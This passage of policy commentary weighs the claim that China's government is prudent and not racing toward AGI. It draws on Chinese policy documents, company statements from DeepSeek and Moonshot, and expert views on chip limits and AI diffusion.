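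She does not deny that the two countries are competing. In her November 2025 post, subtitled "America gets one busy CEO; China gets a five-year plan," she says that China is winning a race to deploy AI in the real world. Jeffrey Ding had made a similar point to her about the importance of diffusion. Campbell (2026) also writes in *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* that China's bet on scale and real-world adoption might prove decisive. This restores some of the force of the "because China" argument. If adoption decides the contest, American rules that slow AI adoption in hospitals or factories could matter more than rules on the most advanced models.

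Chinese policy documents mostly support her argument. Transformer notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through existing industries. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. The five-year plan that China released in the same month as Costigan's post mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

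The weak part of her subtitle is "however defined", because Beijing strongly supports AGI in the sense the Chinese term suggests. That term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and suggests a tool with many uses more than a machine smarter than its makers.

By September 2026, the dozen specialists Thompson consulted were less certain than before that China had no interest in AGI. In a leaked transcript of an investor meeting that May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made clear that he was devoted to building it. Chinese researchers were also publishing more about "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, who calls himself an outlier, thinks Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most people believe. DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as a goal.

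Most of that concerns companies, while Costigan's claim was about the Chinese government. Sheehan was still drawing the same distinction in September, saying that Americans fit each new development into a story about approaching AGI and that China's political leaders do not. But companies can start a race without a government. American companies were pursuing AGI well before Washington took much interest, and Chinese companies could do the same while officials talk about factories.

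The "prudence" in her title has better support. Xi spoke of loss of control that July, and in September the Otago Daily Times, a New Zealand newspaper, ran *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese laboratories may be less prudent than their government. According to Chorzempa, they see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on alignment and security to the Americans and then use the results.

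It is also unclear how much of Beijing's restraint is a choice. China has far less computing power than the United States, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less money. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, thinks people in each country imagine the kind of AGI that suits what the country already has. Chinese researchers expect AGI to come slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans expect software to improve itself very quickly. If the shortage of chips explains most of China's caution, a better supply could end that caution and make Costigan's description of Beijing in March 2026 out of date.
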